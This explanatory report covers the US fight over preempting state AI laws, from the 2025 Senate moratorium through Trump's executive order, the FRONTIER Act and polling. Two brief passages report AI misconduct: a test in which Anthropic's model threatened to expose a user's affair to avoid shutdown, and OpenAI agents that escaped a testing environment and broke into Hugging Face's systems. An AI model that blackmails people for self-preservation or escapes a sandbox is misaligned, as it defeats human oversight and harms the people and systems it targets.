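**States' rights.** Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, led a letter against the ban from Republican governors, 17 of them by the count of Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. They objected to losing the power to regulate AI, however they might use it. Hung (2026) later made a similar point in a law journal, distinguishing a federal law that displaces conflicting state rules from one that allows no local input for ten years.

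Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most prominent case against the ban on grounds of catastrophic risk, in a New York Times opinion article in June. He opened with a test in which Anthropic's own model threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down. He sympathized with the worries about a patchwork of state laws and about China, but argued that ten years was far too long when AI might change the world within two. He said a ban with no federal plan would leave the country with neither state nor national rules. He proposed a federal law requiring frontier developers to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks, and said it could then replace state laws. The law would have applied to Anthropic too, but Anthropic already published much of this information, so complying would have cost it less than it would have cost some competitors.

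Amodei thus accepted nearly all of the patchwork argument but rejected its conclusion. Other groups concerned with dangerous AI mostly used more familiar examples. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the ban to lawmakers' decade of delay on social media. Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047, joined consumer and children's groups in opposing the ban.

### Why did Blackburn make a deal and then drop it?

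On June 29, Blackburn agreed to a version that Cruz hoped would save the moratorium. It cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive practices and people's names, voices and likenesses. Blackburn said the change would protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", according to PYMNTS.

The exemption applied only if the state law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Within hours, Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that the amendment seemed not to protect the laws its drafters wanted to exempt, and would lead to a lot of litigation.

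The ELVIS Act's new protections target AI copies of voices, so AI companies bear almost all of the burden, and a company could have argued that this made the burden disproportionate. The more specifically a state law targeted AI, the less likely it was to qualify for the exemption. An analysis published by the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that the exemption probably would not cover the laws Blackburn wanted to protect.

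The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal. Supporters had promised companies certainty, but Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that lawsuits over the meaning of "burden" would produce a different kind of patchwork.

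Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday, less than 24 hours after making it. She said the text could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*. She also said Congress should pass laws on children's safety and privacy before blocking state laws. The legal criticism fits her explanation, but she didn't say what had changed her mind. Pressure from her state's music industry or from other Republicans may have mattered as much.

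She then joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate voted at about 4:30 on Tuesday morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Cruz blamed the failure on those who "hated the moratorium", and named China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", but not the Republican governors.

### How close was the vote really?

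Cruz and other Republicans who had supported the moratorium until that night were among the 99 senators who voted to remove it. Once the deal had collapsed, a vote to keep the ban would have achieved nothing and could have been used against them later. The only vote to keep the ban came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the budget bill as a whole.

The real division was probably close to even. Andrews counted Blackburn among four Republican senators who had openly opposed the provision from the start. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus joined them, the amendment had 51 votes, just enough to pass. Without Blackburn it would have had 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. Susan Collins of Maine, another Republican, also sponsored the amendment, so there may have been a vote or two to spare. Even so, this count makes Cruz's claim that the compromise could have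 "passed easily" with Blackburn's support more believable than it looks from the final result. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the ban, agreed that the ban had looked as if it might survive just hours earlier.

Even senators who liked the ban also had reason to think it wasn't worth risking the budget bill, which contained Trump's tax cuts. The Senate approved the final bill by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, and the House by 218 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had said she wouldn't vote for a bill that contained the ban. Two more Republican defections in the House would have produced a tie and defeated the bill.

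Blackburn's reversal was the immediate cause of the defeat, but the ban's breadth did more to create the opposition. Because it covered almost every kind of AI law, country musicians, parents, critics of landlords and Republican attorneys general all had the same reason to fight it. A moratorium limited to frontier models would have affected none of the laws on Cantwell's list that these groups cared about. It would also have fit the race argument better, since frontier models are where a legal delay could plausibly help China. Tying the ban to broadband money gave rural states another reason to object, and opposition from Republican governors made it easier for Republican senators to oppose a measure that Trump supported.

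Fear of catastrophe played little part in the Senate's decision. Blackburn opposed the ban to protect children, creators and conservatives. After the vote, Cantwell cited robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. The attorneys general had written about "known harms", a phrase that excludes the mass casualties SB 53 and the RAISE Act were meant to prevent. Amodei and the safety groups added to the opposition, but none of the senators who led it relied on their argument. The two frontier bills survived in July 2025 largely because the ban also threatened more popular laws.

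The Senate removed the ban but did not reject the idea of a race with China. Cantwell said removing the ban would let Congress write a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership in AI", and Guthrie promised to keep working toward preemption.

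## What became of the race argument after the Senate vote?

After the Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025, President Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. He justified the order by pointing to a race with America's adversaries, but he had no power to cancel a state law. In the House, sponsors of the leading federal bill began citing the race as a reason to regulate frontier developers. In 2026, Colorado and Utah pulled back, while Illinois required the outside audits that California and New York had dropped.

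### How did Trump try to stop state laws without Congress?

On July 23, 2025, three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. It recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when they give out AI-related money and avoid funding states with burdensome ones. It added that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

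That fall, House Republican leaders looked for a way to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. Trump encouraged them, but they gave up in early December after members of both parties objected.

On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", and that "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." He didn't name China. He also used the innovation argument, claiming that 50 different sets of rules made compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups".

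Trump's other complaints were mostly unrelated to either argument. He claimed that state laws were making companies build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some states were regulating beyond their borders. He singled out only Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which has little to do with training frontier models. He gave no example of a state law that had slowed an American developer relative to a Chinese one.

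### What could the order do to a state?

The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. Trump suggested arguing, among other grounds, that the laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. a16z had made the same argument against SB 1047. It has been harder to win with that argument since 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states.

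Trump also used federal funding to put pressure on states. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the most "onerous" state laws and make the states that had them ineligible for part of BEAD, the broadband program that Cruz had tried to use in June 2025. The condition covers only "non-deployment" funds, the part that doesn't pay for building networks. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants. One option let a state keep its law if it promised not to enforce it while receiving the money.

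The most direct threat to frontier laws is an instruction to the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both rely on disclosure. The Commerce Department's list also had to include laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A company could argue that a duty to publish its views on catastrophic risk is compelled speech.

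The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when a state law that requires a model to alter "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. This theory hardly applies to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither requires a company to change its model's outputs.

The FTC's statement was due by about March 11, 2026. On July 1, its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposal to treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had replaced that law seven weeks before the vote.

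### Why couldn't the order cancel a state law?

Under the Constitution, a federal statute can override state law, and so can an agency's regulation if a statute gives the agency that power. An executive order instructs the president's own departments and cannot override state law by itself. Trump implicitly accepted this limit when he wrote that his administration had to work with Congress on a national standard and told departments to carry out his order "consistent with applicable law".

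Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". EPIC also told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. That claim is too broad, since a valid FTC regulation can displace a conflicting state rule. But a policy statement only announces how the agency reads a statute, and a court doesn't have to agree.

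No court appears to have ruled on the administration's theories by late November 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law. On May 14, before any judge had decided the cases, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The lawsuits may therefore have had some effect without a court judgment. But Polis had supported a federal pause on state AI laws in 2025, before the task force existed, so he was probably easier to persuade than most Democratic governors.

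### How did the House bill turn the argument around?

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard", a phrase from Trump's order. Trump had told the framework's drafters in that order to leave alone state laws on child safety, most rules on data centers, and states' own use of AI. Child safety groups had helped defeat the moratorium, so exempting child safety laws removed one source of opposition. EPIC still called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

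On June 4, Jay Obernolte, who had helped write the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal rules in return. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards.

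The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) said the draft would turn the existing floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Twelve days after its release, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

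Obernolte and Trahan moved the frontier rules into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said innovation and guardrails were both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries", in a statement published with the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte promised both protection from catastrophic risk and continued American leadership. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, used the innovation argument to support the FRONTIER Act, saying it would leave startups free to build technology.

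The bill is considerably stricter than SB 53.

| Subject | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heavier duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Content of safety frameworks | Company decides how strict to be | Commerce Department sets minimum requirements |
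| Outside audit | None | Every year |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury | Always reportable |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | Commerce secretary can suspend its release, use or development |
| Largest fines | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |
| Changing the thresholds | Legislature decides | Commerce Department can raise them but not lower them |

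Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate. An ordinary audit checks only whether a company follows its own framework.

Franklin's claim about startups is mostly right, but the $50 million in revenue is a three-year total, or about $17 million a year. A startup with that much revenue and $1 billion in AI spending would have to hire auditors, whereas SB 53 would exempt it from the heavier duties. A startup with no revenue would not need an audit, however much it spent. The Commerce Department could only raise the thresholds, so it couldn't extend the bill to much cheaper models if they became dangerous. Newsom had objected to SB 1047 partly for the same reason.

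The emergency power is the part of the bill most relevant to the race with China. If the commerce secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk", a provisional order could stop work on a model for 45 days and a final order for another 90. The total is about 19 weeks, longer than a four-month lead over China, and the secretary could renew the final order. The power would apply to one developer at a time, so that developer's American rivals could keep working. Still, three Republicans sponsored a bill that could delay a leading laboratory far longer than SB 53 could.

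### Which state laws would the bill displace?

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning outside audits, incident reports or disclosures about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own agencies. The clause would spare most of the laws that parents, musicians and attorneys general had fought the moratorium to protect.

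The word "new" could mean duties that a state adopts after the federal law, which would exclude SB 53. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statutes the clause targets. A court would probably give weight to that purpose, though California could fairly argue that Congress should have written it into the text.

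Section 9(b) also has an odd gap. Read literally, it covers disclosure rules, audits and incident reports, but not a ban on unsafe releases like the one in SB 1047. Congress would then displace the mild duties in SB 53 and leave California free to enact the provision that companies feared most. A developer could answer that such a ban would conflict with the commerce secretary's emergency power, or point to one of the bill's exceptions, which lets states regulate the use of AI only if they put no duties on developers over the release of models. That answer might succeed, but section 9(b) doesn't settle the question.

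State whistleblower protections would probably survive too. The June draft had included federal protections for employees, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The sponsors didn't explain the omission in their July statements.

Some critics of the draft liked the new version better. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The preemption covered fewer subjects but would last longer, since section 9 has no three-year limit.

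On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, which would let more protective state laws survive. The bill would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. She has not released the full text. She might move ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

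With a floor, someone has to decide which law is more protective. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and counts the theft of model weights only if someone is hurt, while the July bill counts every theft. If the federal deadline were longer than New York's, New York would be stricter on timing and the federal law stricter on theft. A court could compare the laws as a whole or one duty at a time, and the two methods might lead to different results.

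Floor preemption also wouldn't give companies the uniform rules they had asked for, because any state could add to the federal ones. Butler responds that Congress should match the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to go further, and courts could resolve the remaining conflicts, but companies would have to accept the strictest state rules to get a single standard.

### Would preemption save $600 billion?

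Trevor Wagener, chief economist at the technology trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

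More than 90 percent of the "saving" therefore depends on forecast economic growth. Federal taxes come to about 17 percent of the economy, so $561 billion in revenue would require roughly $3.3 trillion in additional output. Spread over ten years, that is $330 billion a year, or about 1 percent of today's economy.

Removing state laws would have that effect only if the laws were holding AI back a great deal. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them, and the number of laws is a poor measure of how much they slow adoption. A deepfake law and a hiring law each count once, although only the hiring law is likely to affect many businesses.

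CCIA chose its own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and the total depends heavily on them. If faster adoption under preemption produced only half as much extra tax revenue, the total would fall to about $320 billion. Some state laws could increase adoption if businesses adopt AI more readily when they trust it. A fair estimate would also subtract the cost of any harm the laws prevent.

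Even if Wagener were right about state AI laws in general, his figure would have little relevance to section 9(b). That clause covers developers' duties regarding catastrophic risk, and a restaurant or hospital doesn't have to comply with SB 53 to use a chatbot. The estimate is also about domestic growth, so it has no direct bearing on China.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made a more modest argument at a debate in Washington on December 1, 2026. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He wanted one national approach and warned that services might withdraw from states where small companies couldn't afford to comply. His best example came from online safety, where some laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they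 could use to do it. California's and New York's closely matched frontier laws contain no comparable conflict.

### Did the states retreat?

Illinois, by contrast, passed SB 315, which requires independent audits of large frontier developers from 2027. Both the RAISE Act and SB 53 had lost that requirement before they passed. Illinois legislators passed the bill less than six months after Trump threatened to sue states with such laws and withhold broadband money from them, so the threat evidently didn't deter them. They also had less to fear from the innovation argument than California legislators did, because none of the leading frontier developers has its headquarters in Illinois. Trahan and Obernolte later sought to replace the law with a single national standard, but their bill would also require audits.

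Two California bills dealt with auditing but didn't restore the audit requirement that SB 53 had lost. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification was voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and meet standards of independence. The bill would have helped address the complaint that outside evaluators lacked common standards, but its 2025 version didn't require anyone to hire an auditor.

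In Connecticut, CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026. On May 7 it asked Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, to veto the bill, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. This warning was the patchwork argument, which doesn't depend on China. Because SB 5 covers much more than frontier models, Lamont's decision is better evidence of how that argument fared than of any wish to reverse the concessions in SB 53.

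Utah is the clearest case of a frontier AI bill failing under federal pressure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once worked at Google, sponsored HB 286. The bill used almost the same thresholds as SB 53 and would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It would also have required a child protection plan from companies with popular chatbots that minors could reach, and given whistleblowers a right to sue.

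In a February 12 letter, the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, and Fiefia says he withdrew it. The quoted lines give no reason, so it is unclear whether the administration was worried about China, startups or the principle of state regulation. But the bill contained no audit requirement or release ban, and Trump's order had promised to spare child safety laws from his proposed federal framework. Because the White House considered even this mild bill unfixable, it probably objected to state frontier laws in general.

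Despite the setback, Fiefia won the Republican primary in June, beating a sitting state senator by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027. He said Utah lawmakers were also considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to stop companies from picking lenient auditors. Such rules would go beyond what California and New York enacted.

### Did the incidents of summer 2026 change the debate?

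When Houchin introduced the FRONTIER Act with her colleagues in July, she said that an advanced AI system had "just this week" broken out of its developer's testing environment. She apparently meant the OpenAI agents that had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Supporters of SB 1047 had mostly had to argue from forecasts and laboratory experiments, but Houchin could point to a real attack.

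Obernolte and Trahan had already proposed audits and incident reports in early June, so the attack can't explain why the House bill existed. But it gave them a better example and made a16z's claim that safety laws had almost no benefit harder to defend. Trahan's later plan to expand incident reporting fits the same concern, as does the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members from both parties formed in November. Its members want to help Congress respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, without giving up American leadership.

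Opponents of state laws can accept that an incident justifies rules and still insist that Washington should write them. OpenAI took that position in September, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026). It went further than the "light touch" Altman had asked for in 2025. When the leading American laboratory asks for binding rules, its allies can't easily claim that any binding rule would make the United States lose the race. But OpenAI's request didn't help California keep SB 53.

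The talks with China affect a different step in the race argument, the opponents' assumption that American developers would slow down alone. In September, the United States and China agreed to an AI dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If the dialogue led to matching limits on both countries' developers, a safety law would reduce the American lead much less.

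So far, the two governments have only agreed to talk, which doesn't by itself slow either country's AI development. The talks may even help the case for preemption, because California can't negotiate with Beijing. The National Governors Association proposed a similar division of labor on November 22, with the federal government overseeing risks "of national and international scope" and states governing how people use AI in areas states already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Frontier risks fit more naturally under the federal role. Fiefia also said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, although his own bill dealt with such risks. He defends state action by saying that Congress hasn't acted.

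Trump didn't conclude that the country could now slow down. In late September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Before the summer, he had taken some action on safety by ordering federal agencies to offer voluntary reviews of new frontier models. Those reviews fit his version of the race argument because no company has to accept one.

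The summer's incidents probably strengthened the case for federal rules more than the case for state ones. Trahan switched to floor preemption four months after the attack on Hugging Face but only 16 days after Democrats won both houses of Congress. The election is the more likely cause, since she then needed fewer Republican votes in the House and had already faced strong objections from her own party.

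### Where did the fight stand in December 2026?

Concern about China remained strong in Congress, but by then much of it was about chips. A year after Republican leaders had tried to put preemption of state AI laws into the defense bill, members of both parties were trying to add export controls to the next one. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions, according to Lau and colleagues. A scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset had increased support for the effort.

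Preemption had less support. Trahan's revised bill would protect stricter state laws, nearly the reverse of what Cruz wanted in 2025. But even a Democratic Congress can't easily enact it. The party's 56 seats in the new Senate are short of the 60 votes usually needed, and Trump could veto a bill that left California's and Illinois's rules in place.

At the December 1 debate, Fiefia called a three-year ban on state laws "a lifetime in AI". That complaint fits the June draft better than the bill introduced in July. He wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Butler didn't expect one in that time. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted that it would be comprehensive. SB 53 was still in force, and large developers would have to start complying with the New York and Illinois laws a month later.

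## Which arguments persuaded the public, and did elections reward them?

Most voters supported SB 1047 when pollsters gave them both sides' arguments. Opponents outnumbered supporters only in a poll that presented the opponents' side alone. In 2025 and 2026, most voters also preferred stricter AI rules even if the country might lose its lead to China. But very few people chose a candidate because of AI in the 2026 elections, and the local ballot fights over AI were about data centers.

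### How much did wording matter on SB 1047?

In May 2024, David Binder Research asked 800 likely California voters about a proposal that matched the core of SB 1047, and 77 percent supported it (*California Likely Voter Survey*, 2024). In August, Bold Decision asked 1,005 likely voters about the bill by name, and only 28 percent supported it, while 46 percent opposed it (Rosenblatt, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, 2024).

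Binder's question used the catastrophe framing. Respondents learned that developers of the most powerful AI systems would have to test them before release. If a system could cause "catastrophic harm to society", such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, its developer would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the attorney general. The question left out the bill's audits and shutdown rule, its possible compliance costs, and every argument against it.

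Bold Decision used the innovation framing. It first told respondents that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs in five years, which is hard to believe in a state with roughly 18 million jobs. It then described a new state agency and fines of "tens of millions of dollars" for small startups, and said some people expected companies to leave the state or country. It did not mention the harms the bill was meant to prevent.

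The part about the agency was accurate at the time of the poll, because Wiener announced the agency's removal three days after polling ended. The part about startups was misleading, because a company could have owed that much only after spending around $100 million or more on computing. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists which developers the bill covered as one of the points opponents misrepresented.

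Wording probably explains most of the 49-point difference in support, but Bold Decision also offered a neutral answer, which 26 percent chose.

Questions that included both sides' arguments produced results closer to Binder's. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for stricter oversight, set the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons against the harm to innovation in its *AIPI SB1047 California Poll Topline* (2024). Respondents also read that the bill might push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest. Between 56 and 60 percent of each age group still supported the bill.

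That September, AIPI wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a George Mason University researcher who opposed the bill. The first question listed the bill's main requirements, then the opponents' argument that SB 1047 would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, and then the supporters' argument about weapons and cyberattacks. Voters supported the bill by 62 percent to 25, according to the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The order of the arguments probably made little difference, because AIPI got a similar result in July with the opponents' argument last.

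Voters sided with the supporters by a smaller margin, 48 percent to 33, in a later question in which the opponents warned about burdensome rules for startups. But that question also named famous people on each side, including Nancy Pelosi against the bill and Elon Musk for it, so the names may have influenced voters as much as the innovation argument did.

Economic Security Project Action, a cosponsor of the bill, put nearly the same question as Binder's to a national sample.

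| Poll in 2024 | Sample | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May 18–22 | 800 likely California voters | Supporters' only | 77% | Not given |
| Rosenblatt, August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters | Opponents' only | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action, September 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Supporters' only | 78% | 12% |
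| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters | Both | 62% | 25% |

The headline figure in Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) comes from a second question, whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill. Unlike the first question, it did not allow respondents to answer "not sure". In the full results, published in the group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), support was only 2 points higher on the second question, while opposition was 8 points higher. Most people without an opinion therefore seem to have chosen rejection when they had to decide, which suggests that some of the bill's popularity was shallow.

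The polls also covered who should regulate AI. Bold Decision found that voters preferred the federal government to the states by 51 percent to 25. AIPI and Ball found that 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, while 34 percent wanted only federal rules. These results can both be right, because someone may prefer a federal law and still want a state law until there is one.

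### What did polls find on the RAISE Act and the moratorium?

There is much less polling on the RAISE Act. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* reported that 84 percent of respondents supported the bill in a June 2025 poll, but gave neither the poll's sponsor nor its question. Poll results on SB 1047 swung so much that the 84 percent figure is weak evidence without those details.

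Common Sense Media, which fought the moratorium, surveyed 1,022 voters in 2025. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 59 percent opposed putting a ten-year ban on state AI rules in the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50 percent to 31. A larger majority, 70 percent, agreed that Congress should leave state laws alone because a ban "could roll back protections for kids and teens". The wording gave respondents a reason to agree, but Marsha Blackburn and other senators gave the same reason for voting the moratorium down.

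A year later, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters nationwide how much power states should have to regulate AI. Half wanted states to act until Congress did, 20 percent wanted to let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 16 percent wanted to bar them from regulating AI, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Only 20 percent of Republicans wanted a complete ban on state regulation.

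Advocacy groups also used polls to pressure individual members of Congress. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte’s Constituents Oppose Congressman’s Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported that majorities in Jay Obernolte's district opposed his positions on catastrophic risk, chatbots and data centers. The group had campaigned for the RAISE Act, and "weaken" was its own description of his efforts.

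### Would voters give up the lead over China?

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and the American lead in AI, and a majority chose the rules (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). A majority also chose rules in March 2025, when the firm asked 2,299 voters about rules that would make American companies less competitive. Swartz gave no percentages, so the majorities may have been narrow. Republicans were less favorable than Democrats in 2026, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.

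Many people do believe the premise of the race argument. In the 2025 survey, most voters also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reported that the public largely shared the White House's view of a race. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* found that a smaller share, 43 percent of 3,488 adults, called American leadership extremely or very important, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. The 43 percent figure rose to 54 percent among Republicans and fell to 34 percent among Democrats, and the share was more than twice as high among people over 65 as among people under 30.

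Pew also found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was ahead in developing AI, while 12 percent thought the United States was. Capability tests suggest that the United States is ahead. This mistake could help either side of the debate over state AI bills. People who think China is ahead might want to drop every rule to catch up, or they might not worry about a state law endangering an American lead they don't believe exists.

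*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers, in which guardrails drew more agreement than being ahead of China did. Respondents could agree with both, so a question that makes people choose between American leadership and safety rules is more informative than two separate questions.

Forced-choice questions can also be unfair. In its 2026 poll, AIPI found that voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8. The no-regulation option placed all responsibility on the people who use AI, a position few opponents of SB 53 would defend. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight wordings, so AIPI's results show majority support but leave its size uncertain.

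Some people do find the race argument convincing. In discussions held by the research firm Engagious to test messages, some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself (*AI message testing August 2026*, 2026). Most of those men supported a binding international agreement. They accepted the premise about China put forward by the bills' opponents, but saw it as a reason for more regulation. Such discussions can't show how common that view is.

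### Have experiments tested the arguments?

Polls can show which policies people prefer, but not whether an argument changed their minds. To test that, researchers have to give different arguments to randomly assigned groups and compare their answers. No one appears to have published such an experiment on the China race, innovation and catastrophe arguments about a state AI bill.

The closest experiment, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, concerned military AI and took place before ChatGPT existed. All respondents read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. One group then read an article in which a security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead. Two other groups read that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, one in an article quoting Elon Musk and the other in an article quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking. A control group read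 no article. Everyone then rated two statements, one supporting more investment in military AI and one supporting cooperation with China.

The article about staying ahead barely changed people's views. The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The Hawking article gave the same warning about war but had little effect, so the Musk article's effect may have depended on the speaker or the wording. Everyone had read about the arms race first, so people in the control group may already have been thinking about competition. At most, the experiment suggests that repeating the race argument adds little once people have the race in mind. It can't show how voters would react to a claim that SB 53 helps China.

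In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested something closer to the innovation argument. They showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. Promises about AI's benefits can therefore make people less willing to regulate it, although none of the messages claimed that a law would drive companies away.

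In a third kind of experiment, a conjoint, people choose between imaginary policies whose features the researchers vary at random. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method in seven countries, including the United States and China. On average, respondents in every country preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation and preferred international rules to national ones. China was among the countries with the highest support for regulating AI. This is good evidence of what people want when they compare policies calmly, but respondents heard no arguments meant to change their minds.

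### What persuades legislators and governors?

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy on behalf of a think tank (*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, 2023). Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control version only described the organization. Compared with the control, stories raised engagement by 34 percent and expert information by 28 percent. Legislators responded equally to economic and ethical framings, and LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that this was true regardless of party.

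The experiment is strong evidence about attention, because it tested thousands of offices that did not know they were in a study. It is much weaker evidence about votes, because an aide can take an interest in an email about American competitiveness months before any bill exists, and the legislator can still vote for a safety law.

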